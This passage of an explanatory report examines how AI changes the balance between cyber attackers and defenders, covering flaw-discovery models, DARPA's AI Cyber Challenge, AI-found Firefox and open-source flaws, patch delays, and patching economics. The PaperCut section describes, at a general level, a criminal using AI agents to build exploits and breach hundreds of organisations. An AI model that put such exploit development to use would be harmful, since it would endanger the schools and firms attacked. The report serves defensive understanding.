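| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
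| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When both armies are small, the defender's line is thin and the attacker can overwhelm parts of it. As both armies grow, more attackers get through at first. Eventually the defender has enough troops along the whole line, and the attacker can't concentrate any further. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, probably in part because of the cost, and Germany's 1940 invasion plan took advantage of that. If both sides had had twice the money, France might have closed the gap.

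The software model counts the zero-day vulnerabilities that the attacker ends up with. There are N flaws in total, and one unit of effort finds one flaw:

F(A, D) = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

If there are 1,000 flaws and the attacker and defender each independently find a share x of them, the attacker finds 1,000x flaws. The defender has missed a share 1 − x of those, which leaves the attacker with 1,000·x(1 − x).

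| Share each side finds | Attacker finds | Defender has found and fixed | Attacker has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 of these | 90 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 of these | 210 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 of these | 250 |
| 0.7 | 700 | 490 of these | 210 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 810 of these | 90 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 980 of these | 10 |

Better search tools for everyone therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

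The attacker has 90 usable flaws at both 0.1 and 0.9, but has to find 1.1 flaws for each usable one at 0.1 and ten at 0.9. This moves the balance a long way towards defence. The shift is less reassuring if each flaw takes little effort to find, because finding ten is then still easy.

The defender is still at risk after the peak. When both sides find 99.9 per cent of the flaws, the attacker has, on average, one flaw that the defender missed, and a 63 per cent chance of having at least one. The one-gap problem goes away only when the defender has found practically every flaw.

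Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this rise and fall. Full coverage of a point must stop an attack there. A defender with enough resources must be able to cover every point. When the defender has less than that, the attacker must have a real chance of finding a thinly covered point. Finally, the attack must achieve something if it succeeds at any point, and fail if it is stopped at all of them.

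Missile defence probably can't provide full coverage. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, four in five interceptors succeed, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. If ten missiles are fired, two will hit the ship, and if a hundred are fired, twenty will. To keep the number of hits from growing, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, but they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect the attacker to keep benefiting as both sides fire more.

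### What has to hold for the curve to turn

The software model applies only if the supply of flaws is limited. If a program had a million flaws and each side found 1,000, they would have only one in common on average. The attacker would keep the other 999, so defenders would gain almost nothing by searching. The security researcher Eric Rescorla made roughly this argument in 2005, claiming that attackers are unlikely to have rediscovered a flaw that a defender finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a 2017 RAND study that supports this claim but doesn't settle it. The results of their own model match Rescorla's argument when search effort is low, but differ once the searchers start to run out of flaws.

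The model also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only a share r of those flaws, the attacker is left with 1,000·x(1 − rx) usable flaws. At r = 0.8, that number still rises and then falls as search improves, but it peaks later and higher, at about 310. Even when both sides find every flaw, the attacker keeps 200. At r = 0.5 or below, every improvement in search helps the attacker, because defenders leave too many known flaws unfixed.

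New code brings new flaws. If developers add 100 flaws a month and each side finds 90 per cent of them, the attacker gains 9 usable flaws a month. Defenders can avoid this by searching the code before they release it, when most attackers can't see it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the two sides find flaws independently. Defence does better when their discoveries overlap. If both sides use the same tool in the same way, they may find much the same flaws, and the defender will already have fixed most of what the attacker finds. Lohn describes a defender's AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses while the attacker's weaker AI finds a thousand. If both find weaknesses at random, the attacker wins if even one of its thousand is missing from the defender's million. If the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. This overlap protects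 only defenders who run the better tool and act on its results.

### Nine arguments for each side

The number of gaps is only one of the things that make software easier or harder to attack. Lohn collected nine arguments for each side from the literature and considered what AI might do to each. The arguments for defence are:

| Advantage for defenders | What AI might change |
|---|---|
| They lay out the network and choose its software | Small organisations could set up their systems as well as large ones |
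| Backups, manual controls and paper ballots limit the damage | AI can identify risks in advance, but replacing people may remove the manual fallback |
| They can watch their own networks | AI can read records that people have no time for, though attackers may fool it |
| They can install as much computing power as they can afford | They can run bigger models than an intruder who has to stay hidden |
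| Attackers must get past every layer | Defenders can run more layers, and attackers can make more varied attempts |
| They outnumber attackers and share what they learn | More agents can share discoveries, but more people can attack |
| Attacks take time to prepare | Faster preparation would weaken this advantage |
| Attackers risk retaliation or arrest | Governments might trust AI with attacks they wouldn't trust people to carry out |
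| Most attacks are illegitimate | Little direct change |

The arguments for offence are:

| Advantage for attackers | What AI might change |
|---|---|
| They need only one success | More attempts mean that defences must fail less often |
| They choose whom to attack | More software means more targets, though fewer may be easy |
| They choose when to attack | They can react faster to an opportunity, but defenders can also close it faster |
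| They choose a goal, and defenders must guard against all of them | An agent could choose a goal inside a network that its operators can't reach |
| Targets are easy to find, and attackers hide | AI may help defenders trace attackers |
| Defenders must keep their systems running | AI could test fixes and make them safer to install |
| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Faster change hurts whoever has to wait for approval |
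| Developers repeat the same mistakes in many programs | AI could spread one mistake more widely, or vary its code on purpose |
| Many systems depend on one component or supplier | AI may add complexity, but it can also map these dependencies |

Lohn doesn't add these up, and an equal number on each side wouldn't mean the sides were evenly matched. Control over the network and its software may matter most in the long run, because it lets defenders remove gaps instead of searching for them. Even at p = 0.99, cutting the number of gaps from 500 to 50 lowers the chance that at least one is open from 99 to 39 per cent. For some software, engineers can prove mathematically that whole classes of attack are impossible. Even a superhuman AI would then have to attack the assumptions behind the proof, such as reliable hardware.

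Defenders lose other advantages when attackers can search for flaws on their own computers. Inside its own network, a defender can use more computing power than an intruder. But the code of open-source software is public, so anyone can download it and search it in private. Much of the recent AI work on finding flaws has been on open-source software.

### A contest with planted flaws

The share x is hard to measure in ordinary software because nobody knows how many flaws there are. The AI Cyber Challenge avoided this problem by planting flaws. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, where their systems had to find and fix flaws in real open-source projects without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a study of the contest, that the final lasted about 143 hours and that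 each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted 63 flaws. The competing systems found 54 (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), up from 37 per cent and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier, according to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025). Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

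A share of 0.86 is well past the peak of the curve. If an attacker independently found the same share and the defender fixed everything it found, the attacker would be left with about 120 of 1,000 flaws in the model. But the contestants patched only 80 per cent of the flaws they found. At that rate the attacker would have about 270, not far below the new peak of about 310. The 86 per cent also includes every flaw found by at least one of the seven systems, so it describes a defender who runs all seven.

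Many of the planted flaws were easy to find. Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something crashes. In ideal conditions, this found 34 of the 63 flaws without help from a language model. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The contestants found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, 14 of them in Java.

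Reliability mattered at least as much as ingenuity. The winner, Team Atlanta, built most of its lead after close competitors' systems stopped working. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. This is good news for defenders because basic techniques are cheap, but attackers can use them too.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The projects' own maintainers had found and patched one of them in parallel. The sample is tiny, but an overlap of 1 in 18 fits the low end of the curve better than the high end. The teams supplied 11 patches for the real flaws, all in Java and none in C.

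DARPA's cost of about $152 per task is an average over all successful tasks, whether a patch, a proof that a flaw exists, a check of someone else's report or a bundle of related findings. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending in the final at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 72 different flaws found, planted and real, gives about $5,000 per flaw. That overstates what a single team would pay, because the seven teams often found the same flaws.

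After the final, DARPA offered the teams further prizes for using their systems on important open-source software. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Flaws found, confirmed and fixed in 2026

The numbers grew much larger in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

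The best evidence about one large program comes from Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Version 148 fixed 22 security flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6. Version 150 then fixed 271 found by a later model, Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. The earlier search had therefore found at most 22 of 293 flaws, about 8 per cent, although the two searches may not have covered the same code. If Firefox had been running out of flaws, the second search should have found few new ones.

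Mozilla is still optimistic. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This matters for the model because it suggests that AI is finding the existing supply of bugs faster, not uncovering a new kind of flaw. But Mozilla also warned that code may come to exceed human comprehension, as a reader noted in the comments on *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). If that happens, the supply could grow again.

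Two independent searches of the same code would give a better idea of how many flaws are left. If each finds 100 and they have 10 in common, each has probably found about a tenth of the flaws, so the total is about 1,000. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. But two searches with similar AI models would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the total look smaller than it is.

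The curve depends on fixing flaws as well as finding them. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Most open-source projects have not kept up so well. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in them, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the same figures for May.

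| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched by the project | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,450. The patched share is still far below the half needed for the curve to turn. It isn't final, because many reports are recent and patches take time, and users then have to install them. For now, though, Anthropic's models are finding flaws in these projects much faster than maintainers are fixing them.

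People are the bottleneck at each stage. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws by November, and Anthropic says this checking limits how many it can report. The firms confirmed 94 per cent of what they reviewed, but the rate may differ for the rest because Anthropic sends the most serious-looking ones for review first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* warned that without the false-alarm rate for unfiltered output, nobody can tell whether the published examples are typical. It also noted that language models do best on code like the widely used open-source software they trained on. They may therefore find a smaller share of the flaws in less familiar programs.

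False alarms take up time that maintainers could spend on fixes. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which Microsoft and the code-hosting company GitHub turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects. Sending maintainers all the raw findings would have raised the number of flaws "found" without making anyone safer.

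AI can also write patches, but they need checking too. The podcast episode *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) discusses a study of AI-generated patches co-written by Hoodlet, a security researcher. A defender who installed such patches without testing them would fix about half of the flaws it found, which is the point at which better searching stops helping defence. Testing the patches and making a second attempt should improve on that, but would take more human time.

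Attackers have less checking to do than defenders because they can ignore false alarms once they have one flaw that works, and they don't have to keep anyone's software running. They may not need much skill either. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in an add-on for WordPress, a program for building websites, and more than 40,000 sites used the add-on. Otto reported the flaw, but an attacker could have run the same search and kept the flaw secret.

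## The time from a discovered weakness to a working fix

Otto, the reporter who took six hours to find a critical flaw in a WordPress add-on, couldn't fix it. The add-on's developers had to write a patch, and then the owners of more than 40,000 websites had to install it. Attackers can exploit such a flaw on any site until its owner installs the patch, so the time each step takes matters as much as the number of flaws.

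### The PHP flaws, step by step

PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers, and by some estimates more than 70 per cent of websites use it. In October 2026 its developers patched two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. Most of the history is in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), which draws on a statement by the PHP Foundation, the non-profit behind the language.

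| Step | Who acts | The PHP flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Auditors, researchers or attackers | One flaw dates back to an audit in 2024 |
| Report | Whoever found the flaw, if they choose to tell the maker | 11 August 2026 |
| Patch written | The software's developers | 71 days from report to release |
| Patch published | The developers, and companies that distribute the software | 21 October |
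| Exploit built | Attackers, and researchers who want to measure the danger | First known attempt on 17 October |
| Patch tested and installed | Whoever runs each server | About 2 per cent of servers by 22 October |

The longest delay came before the report. After the 2024 audit, the developers knew of no way to use the flaw to break in, and every repair they considered risked breaking existing websites, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair. The few people who knew that part of the code well had other duties, and work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

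That changed on 11 August, when a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them in their own audits. At least four searchers had found the same flaws, although Rescorla doubted that even two would often do so. The foundation's security staff made the fix their top priority, but it still took them ten weeks.

They kept the flaws secret in the meantime. Under this usual arrangement, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker and stays quiet until a patch is ready. The foundation also gave the patch early to companies that package PHP for their own customers, so that those customers could update as soon as the news came out. The flaws stayed secret until the last few days. Rumours appeared on social media on 19 October, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. Early on 21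 October, according to the foundation, one of the packaging companies, Chainguard, released software containing the fix before everyone else had it. The foundation had already brought its own release forward by a day.

The people who run the servers then had to install the fix. On 22 October the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services running affected versions and about 1 million running fixed ones, as Greig (2026) reports in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. Fewer services may be vulnerable than this count suggests, because some distributors add a fix to an old version without changing its number. But the foundation no longer patches versions older than 8.2, and Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

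### What attackers learn from a patch

A patch shows attackers the weakness it fixes. The Morris worm got into machines through a program that didn't check the length of a line it received. If a patch adds that kind of check, attackers know to send an overlong line to machines that haven't installed the patch. They can read the change in the source code if the software is open source, and otherwise they compare the machine code of the old and new versions.

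Turning a patch into an attack was partly automated long before language models. In 2008 the computer scientist David Brumley and colleagues built a system that compared Microsoft programs before and after a patch. For each of five programs, it took minutes to produce an input that attacked the unpatched version. Some of those inputs only crashed the program or leaked information, and turning a crash into a reliable break-in can take much longer.

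The PHP flaws show that attackers can start before a weakness is disclosed, and that an attempt can fall far short of a break-in. CJ Moses, of Amazon's security team, reports that a decoy server recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before disclosure. Whoever sent it used an anonymising network and can't have learned of the flaws from the published patch. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large-scale attempts began shortly after the patch's release. By the following Sunday, 1,187 internet addresses had sent PHP2Shell requests to servers that the security company CrowdSec monitors, according to its report *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026).

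Almost none of this worked. Most modern systems load a program at a different place in memory each time it starts, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which address to target. Engineers had added this protection, a form of hardening, years before anyone knew about these flaws. Spencer McIntyre of the security company VulnCheck told Greig that many of the exploits in circulation were "garbage and nonfunctional". McIntyre's own team had found a way round the protection by 23 October, but only after a lot of work.

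For a few days it was unclear whether attackers had broken into any real organisation. Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, each reported a successful attack, then withdrew the claim. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys, but had deliberately set them up to make the attack easy. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in a campaign with targets in four countries. After two retractions, this single report should be treated with some caution. If it is correct, defenders had about a week after the patch before the first known serious damage, and hardening had given them much of that time.

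### WannaCry

Attackers can also do their worst damage long after a patch comes out. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows network file sharing. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the US National Security Agency's exploit for that flaw. On 12 May someone released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread and then encrypted the files on each computer, with a demand for payment to unlock them.

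WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England, and officials estimated that the health service cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Microsoft had published the patch 59 days before the attack, and the health service's computing agency had sent alerts in March and April telling trusts to install it. The security company Kaspersky found that nearly all infected machines ran Windows 7, which the March patch covered, though some victims used Windows XP, for which Microsoft no longer published free patches.

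The patch gap for the Windows flaw exploited by EternalBlue depends on the attacker. The US National Security Agency, which developed the exploit, could have used it before Microsoft had written a patch. For ordinary criminals, the gap opened on 14 April 2017, when EternalBlue became free to download. An organisation that took a month to install Microsoft's March patch would have closed the gap in time.

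Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped the worm on the day it appeared. Each copy tried to contact a web address and shut itself down if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address, so Hutchins registered it, without realising at first that this would stop the worm. That protected unpatched computers worldwide at once, but only from that version of the worm. Less than seven weeks later, other attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies in many countries.

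### Why equal acceleration can favour attack

AI can speed up the work of both attackers and defenders, but it can still change which side finishes first if defenders spend part of their time waiting, because faster work does not shorten the wait.

Suppose an organisation installing a patch needs 20 days of work to find every affected machine, adjust other programs and roll out the change. It needs another 10 days for testing and approval, which no tool can shorten, perhaps because a trial run has to cover the end-of-month accounts. (Clinical trials impose a similar wait on a new vaccine.) An attacker who starts from the same patch needs 30 days to build an exploit. Both finish on day 30, so the patch gap is zero.

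Now make the work on both sides ten times faster. The patch takes 20 ÷ 10 + 10 = 12 days and the exploit takes 30 ÷ 10 = 3 days, which leaves the organisation exposed for 9 days. For a speed-up of s, the gap is

(20 ÷ s + 10) − 30 ÷ s = 10 − 10 ÷ s

| Speed-up for both sides | Days to install the patch | Days to build the exploit | Patch gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
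| 10 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 0.3 | 9.9 |

The gap approaches but never reaches ten days, the fixed time for testing and approval. To close the gap after a tenfold speed-up, the organisation would have to cut that time to one day.

Speeding up both sides' work equally doesn't always favour attack. If the exploit initially takes only 10 days, the gap is 20 days, and a tenfold speed-up shrinks it to 11 days (12 − 1). The gap grows when building the exploit takes more work than installing the patch, and shrinks when it takes less. Either way, it moves towards the length of the fixed wait. Attackers may also have to wait, for example to avoid setting off an alarm, which would shorten the gap.

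The example counts only the time after the patch is released. When attackers find a flaw on their own, as someone seems to have done with PHP, the time it takes to write the patch counts too. AI can speed up the programming, but the PHP developers spent months deciding which websites they were willing to let the fix break.

### Measured times

RAND's 2017 study of zero-day exploits found that it took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit once someone had found the flaw. Attacks in the real world used to come later than that. Mandiant, a security company now owned by Google, tracked the average time between a patch and the first known attack:

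| Period | Average days to first attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 |
| 2021–2022 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |

Defenders were much slower than attackers by the end of that period. In its 2024 report on data breaches, the telecommunications company Verizon found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use. The average attacker and defender may have been roughly level in 2018, but by 2023 the attacker was weeks ahead. AI probably explains little of that change, because language models were still poor at writing exploits then.

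How quickly attackers exploited newly disclosed flaws varied widely in 2025. On 3 December the makers of React, a popular set of tools for building websites, disclosed a serious flaw, and groups linked to China were trying to exploit it within hours, according to Moses. Adobe issued an emergency patch on 9 September for a flaw in Magento, a program for running online shops. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, found that attacks jumped only after someone published a sample exploit on 22 October, so shop owners had six weeks to install the patch before the surge. One skilled person can set off such a surge by publishing an exploit that others can copy.

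Larger samples suggest that quick exploitation is now normal. CrowdSec's *Exploitation in 2026* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attackers were using 36 per cent of them within a day of publication and another 27 per cent within a week. In the third quarter of 2026, the security company Rapid7 put the average time to exploitation for high-severity flaws at three days. It also found that 71 per cent of exploitation started within a week of disclosure, according to Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

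Organisations have not sped up their patching to match. The rating company Moody's found that patching flaws attackers were known to use took a median of 87 days (Poireault, 2026, in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Verizon found in 2026 that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the known exploited flaws detected on their systems and were taking longer than before to fix them (Sultan, 2026, in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*).

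Defenders also have more patches to install, partly because AI is finding so many flaws. Microsoft's monthly patches for November 2026 covered 1,260 vulnerabilities, 68 of them critical, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Macfinger ClickFix campaign sends DownTheDRAIN infostealer for macOS*.

Rapid7's three days and Moody's 87 are 12 weeks apart, but the comparison is rough. The two companies studied different flaws and different organisations, and one figure is an average while the other is a median. Times to exploit also leave out the many flaws that nobody ever attacks. Recent times can look too short as well, because a flaw disclosed in September and first exploited in December isn't in the September data. These problems don't seem large enough to explain the whole gap.

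It is unclear how much AI has contributed to the latest speed-up. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Yet *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Rapid7 saw AI in only 8 per cent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. Investigators may miss some uses of AI, since an exploit looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it, but people still seem to have run most of those attacks.

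The 87 days probably include a lot of work as well as waiting. If so, many organisations resemble the second example, where the exploit takes less effort than the patch, and AI tools could shorten their gap by speeding up installation. Most of the remaining gap would then be fixed waits.

### Four hours to the first break-in

A campaign against PaperCut, whose software manages printing in schools and offices, shows how little time attackers can need. In late August 2026 PaperCut confirmed that attackers were using two flaws in programs that customers run on their own servers, and released emergency patches. *Agents Gone Wild*, from GreyNoise, a security company that runs decoy systems to watch attackers at work, describes another attack that began on 31 August.

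The attacker, who probably spoke Russian, used AI to develop exploits for both flaws and tested them on a practice network that included a vulnerable copy of PaperCut. Meanwhile, the attacker used a commercial internet-scanning service to build lists of targets. AI agents then did most of the breaking in. They ran on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, according to *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026).

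The attacker went from an empty workspace to running commands on a victim's server in under four hours, and two hours later had administrator rights over that victim's whole network. Once the automated campaign was under way, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. They compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Schools and other educational bodies made up 204 of the victims, apparently because so many of them use PaperCut.

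The patches were only days old when this started. A customer who installed them at once was safe from these two exploits, but one with a ten-day approval process could not have finished in time. The attacker may have learned something from public reports about the flaws, so starting from nothing might take longer than four hours. Four hours is still far less than the three days in the worked example.

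Breaking into a print server was much easier than taking over the network. The agents collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 victims, but gained administrator rights over the whole network at only 12 organisations, about 3 per cent. This fits Lohn's argument for layers, because most of these networks had another defence that worked after the first one failed. GreyNoise doesn't know whether the attacker meant to use this access or sell it, so the later harm could be greater.

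The attacker also had trouble controlling the agents. Their instructions excluded 28 countries, mainly former Soviet states, but Markovic reports victims in several of them, including Russia and Kazakhstan. An attacker who doesn't mind such mistakes can skip checks that a hospital or school has to make before changing its own systems.

### Closing the gap sooner

Automatic updates remove much of the fixed wait. Without the 10 days of testing and approval in the worked example, the organisation needs 20 days and the attacker needs 30. If both become ten times faster, they need 2 and 3 days, and the organisation still finishes first, as it would with any equal speed-up. Web browsers and phones already work much like this, and updating them takes users almost no effort.

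Testing, however, can prevent a faulty update from causing widespread damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. Updating a small group of computers first would have limited the damage, but would have delayed the update for the rest by a few hours or days.

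The gap also disappears when a defender fixes the flaw before attackers hear of it. Developers can do this by searching their code for flaws before they release it. A company that runs its software on its own servers can also do it after release, because it can repair every copy before announcing the flaw. PaperCut sells a version that it hosts itself, but the customers in this campaign ran their own servers, so each had to install the patch separately. The maker of such software can prepare a fix in secret, but has to tell customers about the patch before they can install it. The PHP leaks show that it is hard to keep even the preparation secret.

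A filter in front of the server can block attacks while a patch is being prepared. CrowdSec had a rule for blocking PHP2Shell requests in place 3 hours and 47 minutes before the PHP Foundation released its fix, and the rule stopped requests from 17 addresses before the flaws were officially public (CrowdSec). Such a rule is quick to install because it doesn't change the program behind it, but it may miss an attack written differently. Owners of older PHP systems that will never get an official patch have to keep such a filter working until someone pays to replace the software.

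## Who pays for protection and who decides on it

The patch that would have stopped WannaCry was free, and English health trusts had two months to install it. But installing it took staff time and testing, and perhaps meant switching off machines that hospitals were using. Whether an organisation installs a patch despite such trouble depends on what it expects to gain and who has the authority to decide.

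Many organisations don't take even basic precautions that have been available for years. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19 per cent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

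### When a fix doesn't pay

Suppose a fix costs a firm 100. It would save the firm an average of 60 in losses from attacks, and save customers, suppliers and other outsiders 200. The firm would end up 40 worse off, so it declines, even though society as a whole would have gained 60 + 200 − 100 = 160.

Economists call the 200 an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Much of the careless storage of guns at home happens because people misjudge the risk, but a firm with perfect information could still turn down this fix.

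In 2017 the American credit reporting agency Equifax failed to patch an old web application, and hackers working for the Chinese state took records on about 148 million people. Most had never chosen to deal with Equifax, which gets its data from lenders. Equifax later paid at least $380 million in compensation, or about $2.60 a person. Nobody knows how that compares with the harm, because victims of identity theft can rarely tell which breach led to the theft.

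Taxpayers can end up carrying some of the risk too. After a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan, and the Bank of England judged that the attack had slowed national growth, according to *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* from RUSI, a London defence think tank. The paper also cites a government estimate that cyber incidents cost UK businesses £14.7 billion a year, a figure that excludes losses to households.

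### The attack that doesn't happen

The firm may not even notice the 60 it would save. Suppose an unprotected firm has a 5 per cent chance of a serious attack each year, and the fix halves that. Then 95 per cent of unprotected firms and 97.5 per cent of protected ones avoid a serious attack in a given year. A manager who paid for the fix can't tell whether it worked, and one who refused looks prudent. An insurer with 10,000 customers of each kind could easily see the difference, because it would expect about 500 claims from the unprotected firms and 250 from the protected ones.

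Companies therefore tend to raise their security spending after someone has broken in. Equifax didn't do so even after its competitor Experian suffered a breach of similar size, a few years before Equifax's own. Equifax's own audit had also found eight weaknesses in how it handled patches. The auditors recommended automatic patching tools and a proper list of the company's systems, but Equifax missed the deadlines. Two executives shared responsibility for the work, and their departments communicated badly.

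### Changing the firm's sum

Each change in the table alters what the firm pays or gains in the example above. The figures are only illustrations.

| Change | Cost to the firm | Gain to the firm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Liability for a quarter of outsiders' losses | 100 | 60 + 50 | +10 |
| Full insurance, same premium with or without the fix | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Full insurance, premium falls by 60 with the fix | 100 | 60 | −40 |
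| Regulation, with an expected fine of 50 for not fixing | 100 | 60 + 50 | +10 |
| Automatic updates that halve the cost | 50 | 60 | +10 |

Liability works here once the firm expects to pay more than a fifth of outsiders' losses. That is hard to achieve because victims have to learn of the breach, trace their loss to it and afford a lawyer. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore described a case where liability seems to have mattered. American banks had to refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could more easily blame the customer. British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff had less reason to take complaints seriously.

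Insurance can make things worse, because the fix saves the firm nothing if the insurer covers every loss and charges the same premium with or without it. A premium that reflects the risk restores the original saving of 60, but that figure still leaves out outsiders' losses. Insurance does more to encourage the fix when the firm is also liable for those losses, because the insurer then has a reason to require the fix before offering cover.

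A regulator can fine a firm even if no victim sues. A one in ten chance of a fine of 500, for example, is an expected fine of 50. But the regulator has to choose the right fix, since a rule that makes every firm spend 100 to prevent losses of 80 leaves society poorer. Governments also delay. The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall* (2025) described years of delay to new British cybersecurity legislation. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) urged Parliament to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the government to expand its help for small firms.

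Automatic updates lower the customer's cost of updating rather than changing the penalty for not doing it. The software's maker can do much of the testing once for everybody, and customers don't have to decide each month whether to install updates. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends automatic updates for all devices, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. The NCSC also wants makers to use programming methods that rule out common memory flaws. But a maker, like the firm, weighs its own costs against its own losses. It pays for safer code, while its customers suffer the attacks and usually can't tell safe code from unsafe code when they buy.

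The best measured effect comes from Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for firms that have five basic protections in place, including prompt updates and control over who can use which accounts. The NCSC (2024) reports in its annual review that certified organisations are 92 per cent less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. This is a correlation, and careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate, but self-selection would have to be extreme to explain the whole difference. Suppose certified firms would have made only half as many claims as other firms even without the protections. For every 100 claims from other firms, they would have made 50. They actually made 8, so the protections would still have prevented 42 of those 50, or 84 per cent.

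### Technical problems and political problems

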